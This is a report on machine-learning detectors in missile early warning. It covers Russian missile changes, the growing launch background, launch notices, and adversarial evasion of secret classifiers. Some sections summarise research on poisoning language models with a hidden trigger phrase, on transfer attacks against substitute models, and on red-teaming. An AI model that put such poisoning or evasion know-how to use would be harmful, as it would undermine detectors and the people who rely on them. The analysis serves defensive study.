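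Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August and 6 per cent in September, although Russia fired fewer in September, according to an October Financial Times report summarised in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025). The Financial Times attributed the fall to probable changes to the Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal, which now followed a normal path before diving steeply or manoeuvring near the target.

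Such a change would directly affect software tuned to the older flights. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* notes that Patriot uses algorithms to fine-tune its performance against a given weapon. But the 31-point fall is weaker evidence than it looks. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis from a British defence research institute, uses launch records that the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk compiled.

| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Share |
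|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

These records cover Iskanders and, at least until September, the similar North Korean KN-23. They do not fully match the newspaper's figures, because in the records 37 per cent is the rate for the whole summer, including September. More importantly, the October rate is about the same as the spring rate, so the unusual period is the summer, when Ukraine did better.

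Even that improvement came from a few good nights. Six engagements produced 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions, while Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks, or 72 per cent. If every missile had independently faced the same 37 per cent chance of interception, an attack of average size, between three and four missiles, would have had only about a 19 per cent chance of getting through untouched. Variation in attack size does not fully explain the difference, because even if every attack had been a single missile, the expected share with no interceptions would have been only 63 per cent. Outcomes within an attack were clearly linked, so a monthly average can fall sharply because one or two good nights are missing.

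### Competing explanations

RUSI weighs three explanations for the decline and does not choose between them. A steeper flight path would give defenders less time and let the missile manoeuvre harder near the end of its flight. But Patriot's newest interceptor has hit faster targets in tests, so manoeuvre alone may not explain the misses. Improved decoys would fit reports that Russia changed the missile's software, and a Ukrainian air force spokesman has said that modified missiles carry radar decoys. However, RUSI found no concrete evidence that the decoys had improved. It considers larger coordinated salvos unlikely to be the cause. Ukraine had faced such salvos since the start of the war, and by some readings of the data it intercepted a higher share of missiles when more arrived at once.

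The interception rate also depends on where the missiles are aimed. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, and a missile aimed at an undefended town counts as a failed interception even if nobody fired at it. RUSI reports that Russia had also shifted its strikes towards training sites within 150 to 200 kilometres of territory it held. RUSI still found a downward trend at places known to have a Patriot launcher, with a rate of 15 per cent in 2024 and no month above 30 per cent in 2025. This is better evidence of a real decline than the national average, but it does not distinguish the effect of changes to the missiles from that of an ammunition shortage.

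Interceptors were scarce by autumn 2025, when the Financial Times mentioned slower American deliveries. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) reports that between April and June 2026 Ukraine stopped most drones and cruise missiles but still faced significant shortages of munitions to stop ballistic missiles. A crew short of interceptors may hold its fire, or launch one where it would once have launched two. If each interceptor has an independent 40 per cent chance of success, firing two at each missile stops 64 per cent of missiles, and firing one stops 40 per cent. Rationing could therefore cut the interception rate by more than a third even if the missiles stayed the same.

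The conflicts with Iran in 2025 and 2026 do not yet provide a clear second case, because interception rates there too could reflect rationing, coverage and salvo size. The fighting may also have affected Ukraine's interception rates. By the spring of 2026 the United States had begun combat operations against Iran, and the Defense Intelligence Agency described Western supplies to Ukraine as uncertain because donors had other priorities. Low Ukrainian interception rates in that period would therefore be poor evidence of further Russian improvements.

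### How fast a known missile can change

It is not publicly known when Russia began modifying its missiles or how long the work took. The inspector general described the improvements as recent in a report covering April to June 2025, so they seem to have reached the battlefield within little more than three years of the war's start. A new flight path may need only new guidance instructions, and an adversary can make that kind of change much faster than it can design a new missile.

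The change affected the end of the flight, and none of these accounts mentions satellites missing a launch. As with a wartime reserve mode, the main risk would have been to software that predicts the final path from earlier flights.

This danger remains even with a large archive. Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals at Ukraine between September 2022 and late October 2025. If none of those flights had produced a surprise, the method that gave a limit of 26 per cent for ten flights would put the chance of a surprise on the next flight below about 0.3 per cent. That limit holds only while the missile's owner leaves the missile unchanged, and an owner who sees that the defence has learned the old flight path has a reason to change it.

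## Space launches and conventional missiles as a changing background

A detector's data can shift even when the weapons it is meant to find stay the same. Most of what a warning system detects is benign background, which has changed over the past decade as companies launched many more satellites and several states fired large numbers of conventional missiles in war.

### How the background has grown

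The world now attempts more than three times as many orbital launches a year as it did in 2016.

| Year | Orbital launch attempts |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 85 |
| 2022 | 186 |
| 2023 | 223 |
| 2024 | 263 |
| 2025 | 329 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 286 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, as reported in Aviation Week's *Space Ops*. The record of 329 for 2025 comes from *Satellite statistics* on his site, Jonathan's Space Pages. Other counts differ slightly. According to AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026), SpaceNews counted 324 for 2025 because it left out five Starship test flights that were not meant to reach orbit. At the pace so far, 2026 will end with about 308 launches, slightly below the record.

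US space launches rose from 109 in 2023 to 181 in 2025, accounting for 72 of the 106 extra launches worldwide over that period. SpaceX's Falcon rockets made 134 flights in 2024, about half the world total. A US warning crew can know the time and place of nearly all these launches in advance, but for a Russian or Chinese crew they are foreign launches.

The background was also busy during the Cold War, but with a different mix of events. Jonathan's Space Pages lists 1,123 known suborbital launches (flights that come back down without reaching orbit) in 1970, the most in any year. Training data recorded in that period would include many missile tests and very few commercial satellite launches.

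Wars have added bursts of conventional missile launches to the background. The launch records in RUSI's study of the Iskander add up to 385 Russian ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine between January and 24 October 2025, or about 1.3 a day. Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in April 2024, about 180 or more in October 2024, and roughly 550 in twelve days in June 2025, by Israeli estimates. Further fighting with Iran in 2026 added more.

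### How often a harmless event becomes a false alarm

The expected number of false reports of an attack each year is the number of benign events multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to a false report. If that chance is one in 10,000, then 300 events a year produce 0.03 false reports, or one every 33 years on average. If the number of events rises to 3,000 a year and the detector judges each one as well as before, there is a false report about every three years. The chance of at least one in a decade rises from 26 per cent to 95 per cent.

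This is a prior shift, a change in how common each kind of event is. It also makes each alarm less believable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in 1,000 and that the detector would certainly report it. The chance that a report is genuine is then about

0.001 / (0.001 + r × N)

If benign events rise from 300 to 3,000 a year, the share of reports that are genuine falls from about 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. A crew that still treated alarms as it did ten years earlier would overestimate the chance that an alarm was genuine.

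Even 3,000 events a year may be too low. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, which implies about 4,400 to 14,600 events a year if crews work two shifts a day. That is well above the public counts of space launches and ballistic missiles, so it probably includes many smaller rockets. At one false report per 10,000 events, there would be a false report every eight months to just over two years. Strategic warning software may dismiss most small rockets easily, in which case they should count for less than larger ones.

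### How the mix changes the error rate

So far we have treated r as fixed, but it is an average over different kinds of event. A detector should rarely misclassify a Falcon rocket leaving Florida, because it has detected hundreds of these launches. It is more likely to misclassify a new rocket, a launch from a new site or a missile on an unusual path.

Suppose the chance of a false report is one in 100,000 for a familiar event and one in 100 for an unfamiliar one. If 0.9 per cent of events are unfamiliar, the average chance is one in 10,000, and the unfamiliar events cause 90 per cent of the false reports. The table shows the effect of changing the mix.

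| Benign events a year | Share unfamiliar | Average error rate | One false report every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 33 years |
| 3,000, with all the growth in familiar events | 0.09% | 1 in 53,000 | 18 years |
| 3,000, with the same mix as before | 0.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 years |
| 3,000, with more unfamiliar events | 3% | 1 in 3,200 | 13 months |

Ten times as many events can therefore make false reports about twice or 30 times as frequent. The record of space launches suggests that the number of novel launches has grown at least as fast as the total. New rockets, or new versions of existing ones, made four first flights in 2016, nine in 2022 and 16 in 2026 up to early December. They made up about 5 per cent of all launches in 2016 and 2022 and nearly 6 per cent in 2026. Many of these flights only added boosters or a different upper stage to a known rocket, so they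 would not all produce equally unusual data for a detector.

Hayes notes that warning satellites also detect benign heat sources other than rockets, such as jet afterburners. Heavier air combat therefore changes the background too.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken unusual sunlight in clouds for missiles, according to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*

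The Soviet software followed rules rather than learning from examples, but it failed as a trained model might. Its designers had evidently not prepared it for sunlight at that angle, and it had no way to flag unfamiliar input. A single cause produced several false detections, so their number was not evidence that any of the missiles was real.

Petrov caught the error by comparing the satellite warning with his own expectation of what a real attack would look like. His distrust of the new system also helped. But if the United States had opened a war with five missiles aimed at Soviet command centres, the same expectation would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

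### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early warning radar detected a rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Russian officers mistook it for an attack with US submarine-launched missiles. The rocket had four stages, climbed to about 1,450 kilometres and was larger than those scientists had usually launched from Andøya.

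The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alert ended. How close Russia came to deciding to fire is disputed.

Unlike the Soviet satellites in 1983, the radar was observing a real rocket, and a second sensor would have confirmed its presence. More measurements of its path settled whether it was a threat, but taking them required time that a shorter flight might not have allowed. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

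### Oreshnik and the hidden payload

A conventionally armed missile can be harder to dismiss than a research rocket, because the same missile may be able to carry a nuclear warhead. Russia first fired Oreshnik, a medium-range ballistic missile of this kind, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, from the state outlet Sputnik, calls the strike a test under combat conditions with a non-nuclear warhead. Russia fired Oreshnik again at the Lviv region in January 2026 and at Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv, on 24 May 2026. The total was still three in September, according to *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (Mukhina, 2026).

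Alberque and colleagues report that Russia notified the United States before the first strike. The Kremlin said an automatic message had gone out about 30 minutes before launch. In June 2026 Russia again warned the United States, this time of a possible launch before 14 June, according to media reports relayed by Radio Svoboda. *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns* (Orlova, 2026) reported that Ukraine's air force had issued a public warning for 12 June. There had been no fourth strike by September, so a launch doesn't always follow advance notice.

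Infrared satellites cannot detect whether an Oreshnik missile is carrying a nuclear or a conventional payload, because they see the plume from the rocket motor, which burns the same propellant in the same way in both cases. A heavier payload slows the missile's acceleration a little, but a tester can make a conventional payload weigh the same as a nuclear one. Counting the warheads does not distinguish them either, since six conventional warheads can separate just as six nuclear ones would.

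The plume data are the same whether or not the payload is nuclear, so a model cannot learn to tell the two cases apart, just as it cannot tell a warhead from a perfect decoy. A crew that put the chance of a nuclear payload at 1 per cent before launch should still put it at 1 per cent after seeing a perfect recording of the plume.

Past use is also weak evidence of what a missile is carrying, because Russia would not choose a nuclear payload at random. Even if it did choose at random from a fixed mix, three conventional firings would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a nuclear share as high as 63 per cent. The same calculation gives a very low limit for Iskanders and Kinzhals, which can also carry nuclear warheads, because Russia has fired hundreds of them. A model trained on those firings would learn that an Iskander plume means a conventional strike, and it would be right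 until Russia chose to use a nuclear warhead.

Software could also misclassify an Oreshnik launch. The US Defense Department said the missile was based on the RS-26, which Russia had tested as an intercontinental missile. If the two have similar boosters, software may label a regional strike as a strategic missile launch while the engines are still burning. The missile's speed at burnout and direction of flight should help correct the label, though neither would reveal the payload.

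### Advance notice as outside information

Since the sensors cannot always distinguish a test from an attack, states tell each other about launches beforehand. Notice changes the prior, the probability that a crew assigns to an attack before it looks at the sensor data. In terms of odds,

odds of attack after notice = odds before × P(notice | attack) / P(notice | test)

Suppose the odds that a launch from a certain area is an attack are 1 to 1,000, and that an attacker would send a false notice 5 per cent of the time. The value of the notification system then depends on how reliably the state announces its tests.

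| | State announces 95% of tests | State announces 50% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of attack if there was notice | 1 to 19,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Odds of attack if there was none | 1 to 53 | 1 to 530 |

When a state reliably announces its launches, an unannounced one is a strong warning sign. But if it announces only half its tests, the lack of notice nearly doubles the odds that a launch is an attack, which is little help to a crew with minutes to decide. Notice is also most valuable for unfamiliar rockets, which the detector classifies least reliably.

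The model for such arrangements is the US-Soviet agreement signed on 31 May 1988. Each side must announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. According to the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists, a notice is valid for four days, and a state does not have to report that it has postponed the launch within those days or cancelled it. The agreement may not cover an Oreshnik strike if Oreshnik is only a medium-range missile. Half an hour's warning is also far less than the agreement requires.

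For launches at home, the United States can use its own schedules. The STRATCOM instruction defines a domestic missile event as a planned US or Canadian launch from either country or from one of their platforms, and includes scheduled foreign launches from their test ranges. Hayes quotes three types of domestic or cooperative launch:

| Type | Will the sensors detect it? | Could it become a reportable event? |
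|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably | Yes |
| 2 | Probably | No |
| 3, research rockets | Possibly, though not expected | Not stated |

The 1995 research rocket resembles Type 3. Crews are likely to have few recordings of events they do not expect to see, so this category is a useful source of test cases for a trained model.

A model that takes launch notices as input could learn to ignore any launch that comes with one, including an attack made under cover of a notice, because every announced launch in its training data was harmless. A safer design runs the model on the sensor data alone, then applies the notice only if the time, place and direction all match. The number of missiles should match too. The pact between India and Pakistan, for example, allows several launches in one five-day window, which Alberque and colleagues say can deepen fears of a surprise attack combined with a test.

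### Who gives notice now

The 1988 agreement has outlasted related arms treaties. Alberque and colleagues find no reported disruption since it entered into force, and infer from the lack of accusations that both sides still complied after New START expired in February 2026. Their inference is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect because most compliance data are confidential.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock, exchanging data from both countries' warning systems. The plan would eventually have covered space launches and many shorter-range missiles. It could have given a crew independent measurements of a puzzling launch, whereas a launch notice gives only the other side's word. The centre never opened, because the governments disagreed about missile defence and about funding, liability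 and tax.

The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement of 2002, extends advance notice to other countries and to space launches. It asks its 145 members for the general class of rocket, the launch window, the area and the direction. Alberque and colleagues call compliance "spotty". Russia began sending notices in 2004 and suspended them in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The United States started in 2010. It is impossible to judge from open sources whether either country now complies fully. China, North Korea and Pakistan, whose missiles are among the fastest-changing, are not members.

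On 6 July 2026, China fired a missile about 7,300 kilometres from a submarine in the South China Sea into the Pacific. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) reports that China gave Australia about 23 hours' notice but the United States and Japan only a few hours. New Zealand's foreign minister also spoke of "hours" of notice, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. The missile came from waters that China protects for its missile submarines and flew a realistic path, so Rodgers and colleagues argue that the test looked like a real attack in several ways. Navigation warnings suggest that China may have planned a second launch, over Japan, that did not take place.

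On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, argues that notice does not constrain a country's military development. China may still see a drawback, as it has resisted a formal agreement with the United States partly because it worries about intelligence gathering.

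A state cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two countries' notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and India did not use its hotlines to explain what had happened.

### More events to test against

A busier background also gives engineers more real events to check their sensors against. If a system detects all of 85 known launches, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 3.5 per cent of such launches. With 286 launches, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. Companies announce most launch times, so engineers know when a plume should appear. They can also compare how old and new satellites record the same rocket, which is especially useful while the United States is replacing its warning satellites.

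Missiles fired in war provide examples that space launches cannot. They often use solid fuel, burn briefly and fly in groups, at times their owner tries to keep secret. Engineers can use them to test whether software links the right bright spots into tracks when many missiles fly at once. But most are short-range, so they reveal little about how an intercontinental missile looks late in its boost phase. Space launches are also less varied than their number suggests, because about half use one family of rockets.

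The extra events help less in proving that false alarms are rare. Suppose leaders will accept one false report every T years. If the system sees N benign events a year, its error rate per event must be at most 1/(N × T), and showing this takes about 3 × N × T events without a false report. Collecting that many events takes about 3 × T years, whatever N is. For example, showing that false reports come at most once in 33 years would take about a century of records without a false report, whether the system sees 300 events a year or 3,000.

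## Whether an adversary could exploit a secret model's training data

An adversary can make a trained detector less reliable by building a new missile, even without knowing that the detector exists. It could reduce the detector's reliability further if it worked out what the detector had learned and chose its changes accordingly. A warning model is secret, and outsiders cannot feed it examples and observe its outputs. But the adversary's own test flights supplied much of the training data, so it may be able to guess some of what the model learned.

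### The argument in steps

1. A country that tests a missile knows which flights foreign satellites, ships and radars could have recorded, so it knows roughly what the signature library contains on that missile.
2. It knows how infrared sensors and radars work, from published physics and often from running its own.
3. It can use its own records of the flights to train a substitute model on similar data.
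4. Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so a change that fools the substitute may also fool the real model.
5. It can make that change to a real missile at an acceptable cost, and be confident enough of the result to rely on it in war.

The history of missile testing supports the claims about flights and sensors. Experiments in other fields support the claim about shared weaknesses, though their results vary widely. There is no public evidence that any state has altered a missile to fool a trained warning model.

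Computer security researchers study attackers in a similar position. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses and has similar data, but cannot query it. A missile designer would know less, because the developers' simulations, their recordings of other countries' missiles and their choice of features are all secret.

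Spies could fill some of these gaps. The adversary could also launch missiles and watch for visible reactions, such as a change in alert status, but it would learn less this way than by querying the model. If a substitute model correctly predicted the reactions to 20 launches, the adversary could be 95 per cent confident, by the method used earlier for test flights, only that the substitute is wrong about fewer than 14 per cent of such launches. A reaction also may not reveal the model's output, because people decide how to react. And the adversary would learn little from 20 ordinary launches about how the model would treat an altered missile.

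### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can change a malicious example x into x′, but each changed feature has a cost. If W(x, x′) is the total cost and ΔU is what the adversary gains by escaping detection, it makes the cheapest change that works, provided that

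W(x, x′) < ΔU

A spammer, for instance, will not change an email so much that it no longer sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for handling drift are inadequate here, because they account for data changing over time but not for data changing in response to the classifier.

In an invented example, a missile detection model adds up three abstract features and reports a threat when the score is 10 or more. An adversary's missile scores 14. Avoiding a report would be worth 6 units to the adversary, but it would take money and reduce the missile's payload and reliability.

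| Feature changed | Fall in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 9 |

Changing A and B together lowers the score to 9. This takes 3 units from the adversary's payoff, leaving a net gain of 3. Changing C would also work, but would leave the adversary worse off than changing nothing. The defender can respond by lowering the threshold to 9, so that any successful change has to include C, but this will cause more false alarms. The defender could instead ignore A and B, but would lose whatever they contributed to recognising unaltered missiles.

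This calculation assumes that the adversary knows the model. If the adversary has only a substitute model, let q be the chance that the change also works on the real one. Changing A and B is then worthwhile only if 6q > 3, so q must be above 50 per cent. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* criticised earlier work for assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it.

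*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar game in which the defender moves first. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant may then pay to change its features before being classified. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes its features only if the cost is below 2. In one example, a school favours children from homes with many books, and parents could exploit this by buying books nobody reads. Jury can allow for this by requiring more books than it would if parents were honest, much as the missile defender lowered its threshold.

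Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to compute a nearly optimal classifier when the effort needed for a change depends in a simple way on its start and end points. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard to find even a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. The theory therefore supports leaving a margin for easy changes, but does not guarantee that a defender can find the best possible model.

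### Does secrecy help?

Hardt and colleagues warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, went further and showed that secrecy can harm the party that keeps the secret. They define the "price of opacity" as

error when people respond to their guess at the classifier − error when they respond to the real one

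In the paper's main example, a bank hides its rule for approving loans. Some applicants guess the rule wrongly and change the wrong things, so the bank rejects people it would have accepted under an open rule. If many of those people would have repaid their loans, the bank makes more mistakes.

The result probably supports secrecy for missile warning. Someone who knows the rule can evade it at least as well as someone who is guessing, so secrecy can only increase rejections. Extra rejections hurt a bank when good applicants fail, but the operators of a warning system never want an attacking missile to pass as harmless. However, secrecy also means that fewer outside experts can look for the model's faults.

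A leak could do lasting harm, since the need for formal approval limits how quickly engineers can replace a compromised model.

### When each side keeps adapting

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when a model changes the data it will later be used on. The new data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model's settings, θ. Developers retrain on these data, which changes the model and therefore the data again. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged.

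Repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function that training minimises, and β limits how abruptly the slope of that function can change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, five rounds remove about 97 per cent of the distance.

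If the data respond too strongly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining can fail to settle on one model. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this approach replaces assumptions about each person's costs and goals with an assumption about how smoothly the data respond. That assumption is doubtful for missiles, because a state either fields a new type or does not. Five rounds would also take 15 years even if an adversary changed its missiles every three years, roughly the period in which Russia's changes to the Iskander-M appeared over Ukraine.

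If an adversary learns nothing about the model, its missiles do not depend on the model and ε is zero. The defender then faces ordinary distribution shift, which may still be large. Russia can at least see which of its missiles Ukraine intercepts, so it can respond to the defence. An opponent gets far less feedback from a strategic warning model.

### Evasion by way of a substitute model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the alteration against a substitute model and then uses it on the real one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tests nine such attacks on 181 image classifiers. The table gives average error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The developers of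 the "defended" models had prepared them for such attacks.

| Real model | No attack | Attack designed on an undefended substitute | Attack designed on a defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6% | 77% | 21–28% |
| Defended | 12% | 15% | 19–21% |

The attacks work best when the substitute matches the real model in whether it is defended. Fenaux and colleagues calculated that revealing whether a model is defended helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, though by about one percentage point at most. A missile designer is unlikely to know whether the detection model is defended.

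Many transfer experiments give the attacker an unrealistic advantage by training the attacker's substitute model and the target model on the same images. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, removed this advantage by training substitutes on separate images collected from the internet. The attacks then reduced the target's accuracy by about 21 to 61 per cent, depending on the substitutes, compared with 58 to 72 per cent when the substitutes and target shared data and categories. Training on separate data is closer to the missile case, where the tester has its own records of a flight but not the foreign satellite's recording.

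Jalwana and colleagues also found that models with fewer categories were harder to fool. Accuracy fell by an average of 31 per cent for models with two categories and 50 per cent for those with 25. Part of the difference may arise because a model that guesses between two categories is still right half the time. Even so, the result suggests that a model choosing among many missile types would be easier to fool than one that only separates missiles from everything else.

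Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to a model's vulnerability to transferred attacks. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that commercial image services with similar accuracy differed in how well they resisted these attacks. An adversary could therefore infer little about a warning model's vulnerability from knowing that it performs well.

Image experiments carry over poorly to missiles in one respect, because the attacker in those experiments edits a digital file. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could change every pixel's colour values by up to about 3 per cent. A missile designer can change only the missile, and the atmosphere, the viewing angle and the sensor's noise then alter how that change appears in the satellite's image. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for a military research centre linked to NATO, argues that attacks are especially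 likely in war because the opponent has the most control over the environment. That argument only partly applies to missile warning, because the defender controls the satellite.

### Malware that drifts and evades

Malware detection is a closer comparison, because a malicious program has to keep working after its author disguises it, just as an altered missile still has to fly. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a detector that faced both drift and deliberate evasion. Between 27 and 50 per cent of the malware families in each month's data had not appeared the month before. The developers updated the detector monthly with 500 labelled examples.

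| Attacker | Success against the undefended detector | Lowest success reported after special training |
|---|---|---|
| Has full access to the model and edits its input directly | 100% | 3.2% |
| Sees only the model's scores and must keep the program working | 13% | About 3% |

The second attacker's success rate fell to about 5 per cent when the developers trained the detector on disguised versions of recent malware. It fell to about 3 per cent when they also disguised the older malware in the training data, but the detector then recognised much less of the ordinary malware.

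The protection detectors gained from training on disguised programs did not extend to the attacker with full access, who still beat them every time. The disguise method that succeeded 13 per cent of the time here beat an older type of detector more than 90 per cent of the time, so the success rate depends heavily on the model.

For missile warning, the gap between 100 and 13 per cent suggests that secrecy and physical limits both help the defender, though the experiment does not separate their effects. The 13 per cent probably overstates what a missile designer could achieve, because the malware attacker could make up to 240 scored attempts on each program and a designer gets none. But the malware detector's defenders also had an advantage, since they received hundreds of new labelled examples a month.

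### Poisoning through staged tests

Poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

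The attack worked on models of every size with as few as 250 poisoned documents, though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned text made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. One hundred documents were not enough. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

The finding matters for missiles because it shows that a large archive of clean data does not necessarily dilute the effect of a few bad examples. The figure of 250 does not carry over, because language models are far larger than a missile classifier needs to be, and 250 flights is about as many as US officials in 1979 expected a dozen new Soviet missile types to need.

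The language-model attackers also wrote the trigger and the response. A missile tester supplies real measurements, and foreign analysts label them. Staged flights can make the training data unrepresentative, but they cannot make the labels false unless the tester also deceives the analysts.

A few staged flights could be more effective when developers rely on simulation, because any mistake the flights caused in a threat model would carry over into every simulated launch. This is an inference from how developers use threat models, and there is no public case of a state deliberately using flights this way.

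A tester that stages flights to mislead observers learns less about its own missile, as it does when it keeps a wartime reserve mode out of its tests. Twenty successful flights would let it be 95 per cent confident that the missile is at least 86 per cent reliable. If ten of them were staged, it could only be that confident of 74 per cent reliability.

### Provoking false alarms

An adversary could also try to make operators distrust a working detector. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a War on the Rocks article by US naval officer Frank Nuño and scientist Vaughn Standley, warns that operators will hesitate to declare an emergency if they have been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy." It discusses information and cyber warfare, not trained models.

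As with a busier background, more false reports make each report less believable, and crews who notice the change may demand more evidence before acting. Engineers may also retrain the model not to report events like those that caused the false alarms, which would make it more likely to miss a real attack that resembles them.

But the defenders may believe a false alarm, and could then launch a nuclear attack on the state that provoked it. Each alarm also gives them a new recording to study. A cautious government would therefore have strong reasons not to use this method against strategic warning systems, though it might take the risk with regional ones, where a false report is less dangerous.

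### Physical and practical obstacles

A long-range missile needs a great deal of energy, much of which is detectable. An intercontinental missile's plume is so bright at its peak that an adversary would have to hide over 99 per cent of that brightness to stay below the estimated detection threshold. This brightness protects launch detection much better than it protects identification of the missile's type, which can depend on a few seconds' difference in burn time.

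A second sensor also helps, but how much it helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose an infrared sensor and a radar each recognise 90 per cent of attacking missiles, their errors are independent, and an adversary reduces the infrared sensor's rate to 50 per cent.

| Rule for a warning | Chance of a warning before the change | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 95% |
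| Both must agree | 81% | 45% |

To hide an attack, an adversary has to fool both sensors under the first rule but only one under the second. Nuño and Standley describe a similar problem in the separate US system for detecting nuclear explosions, where software that waits for several sensors to agree can miss real events, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome." But requiring agreement makes it harder to provoke a false alarm, so no single rule is best against both dangers. The US avoids some of this trade-off by letting one sensor system release a first report and seeking confirmation afterwards.

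The adversary's greatest difficulty is that it cannot check before a war how an altered missile will affect the real model's output. It can test the missile against any number of substitute models, but these may all differ from the real one in the same way. A change meant to make an attack look smaller might even lead the real model to report a larger one.

### Testing by the defender

Defenders can attack their own model directly, so they should find its weaknesses more easily than an outsider. The main public US effort of this kind is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It aims to build a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their faults. DARPA says that researchers have confirmed risks such as data poisoning and evasion mostly under well-controlled conditions, and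 that the operational risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown." The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA there was no well-developed way to assess systems already in use.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team must consider effects on several sensors at once. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, to show how much access matters. Both conditions are relevant to missile warning, where an attacker would face at least two kinds of sensor and know little about the software.

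SABER covers autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, so its results will not directly show how a missile detector would perform. It is not publicly known whether a similar red team tests strategic warning software.

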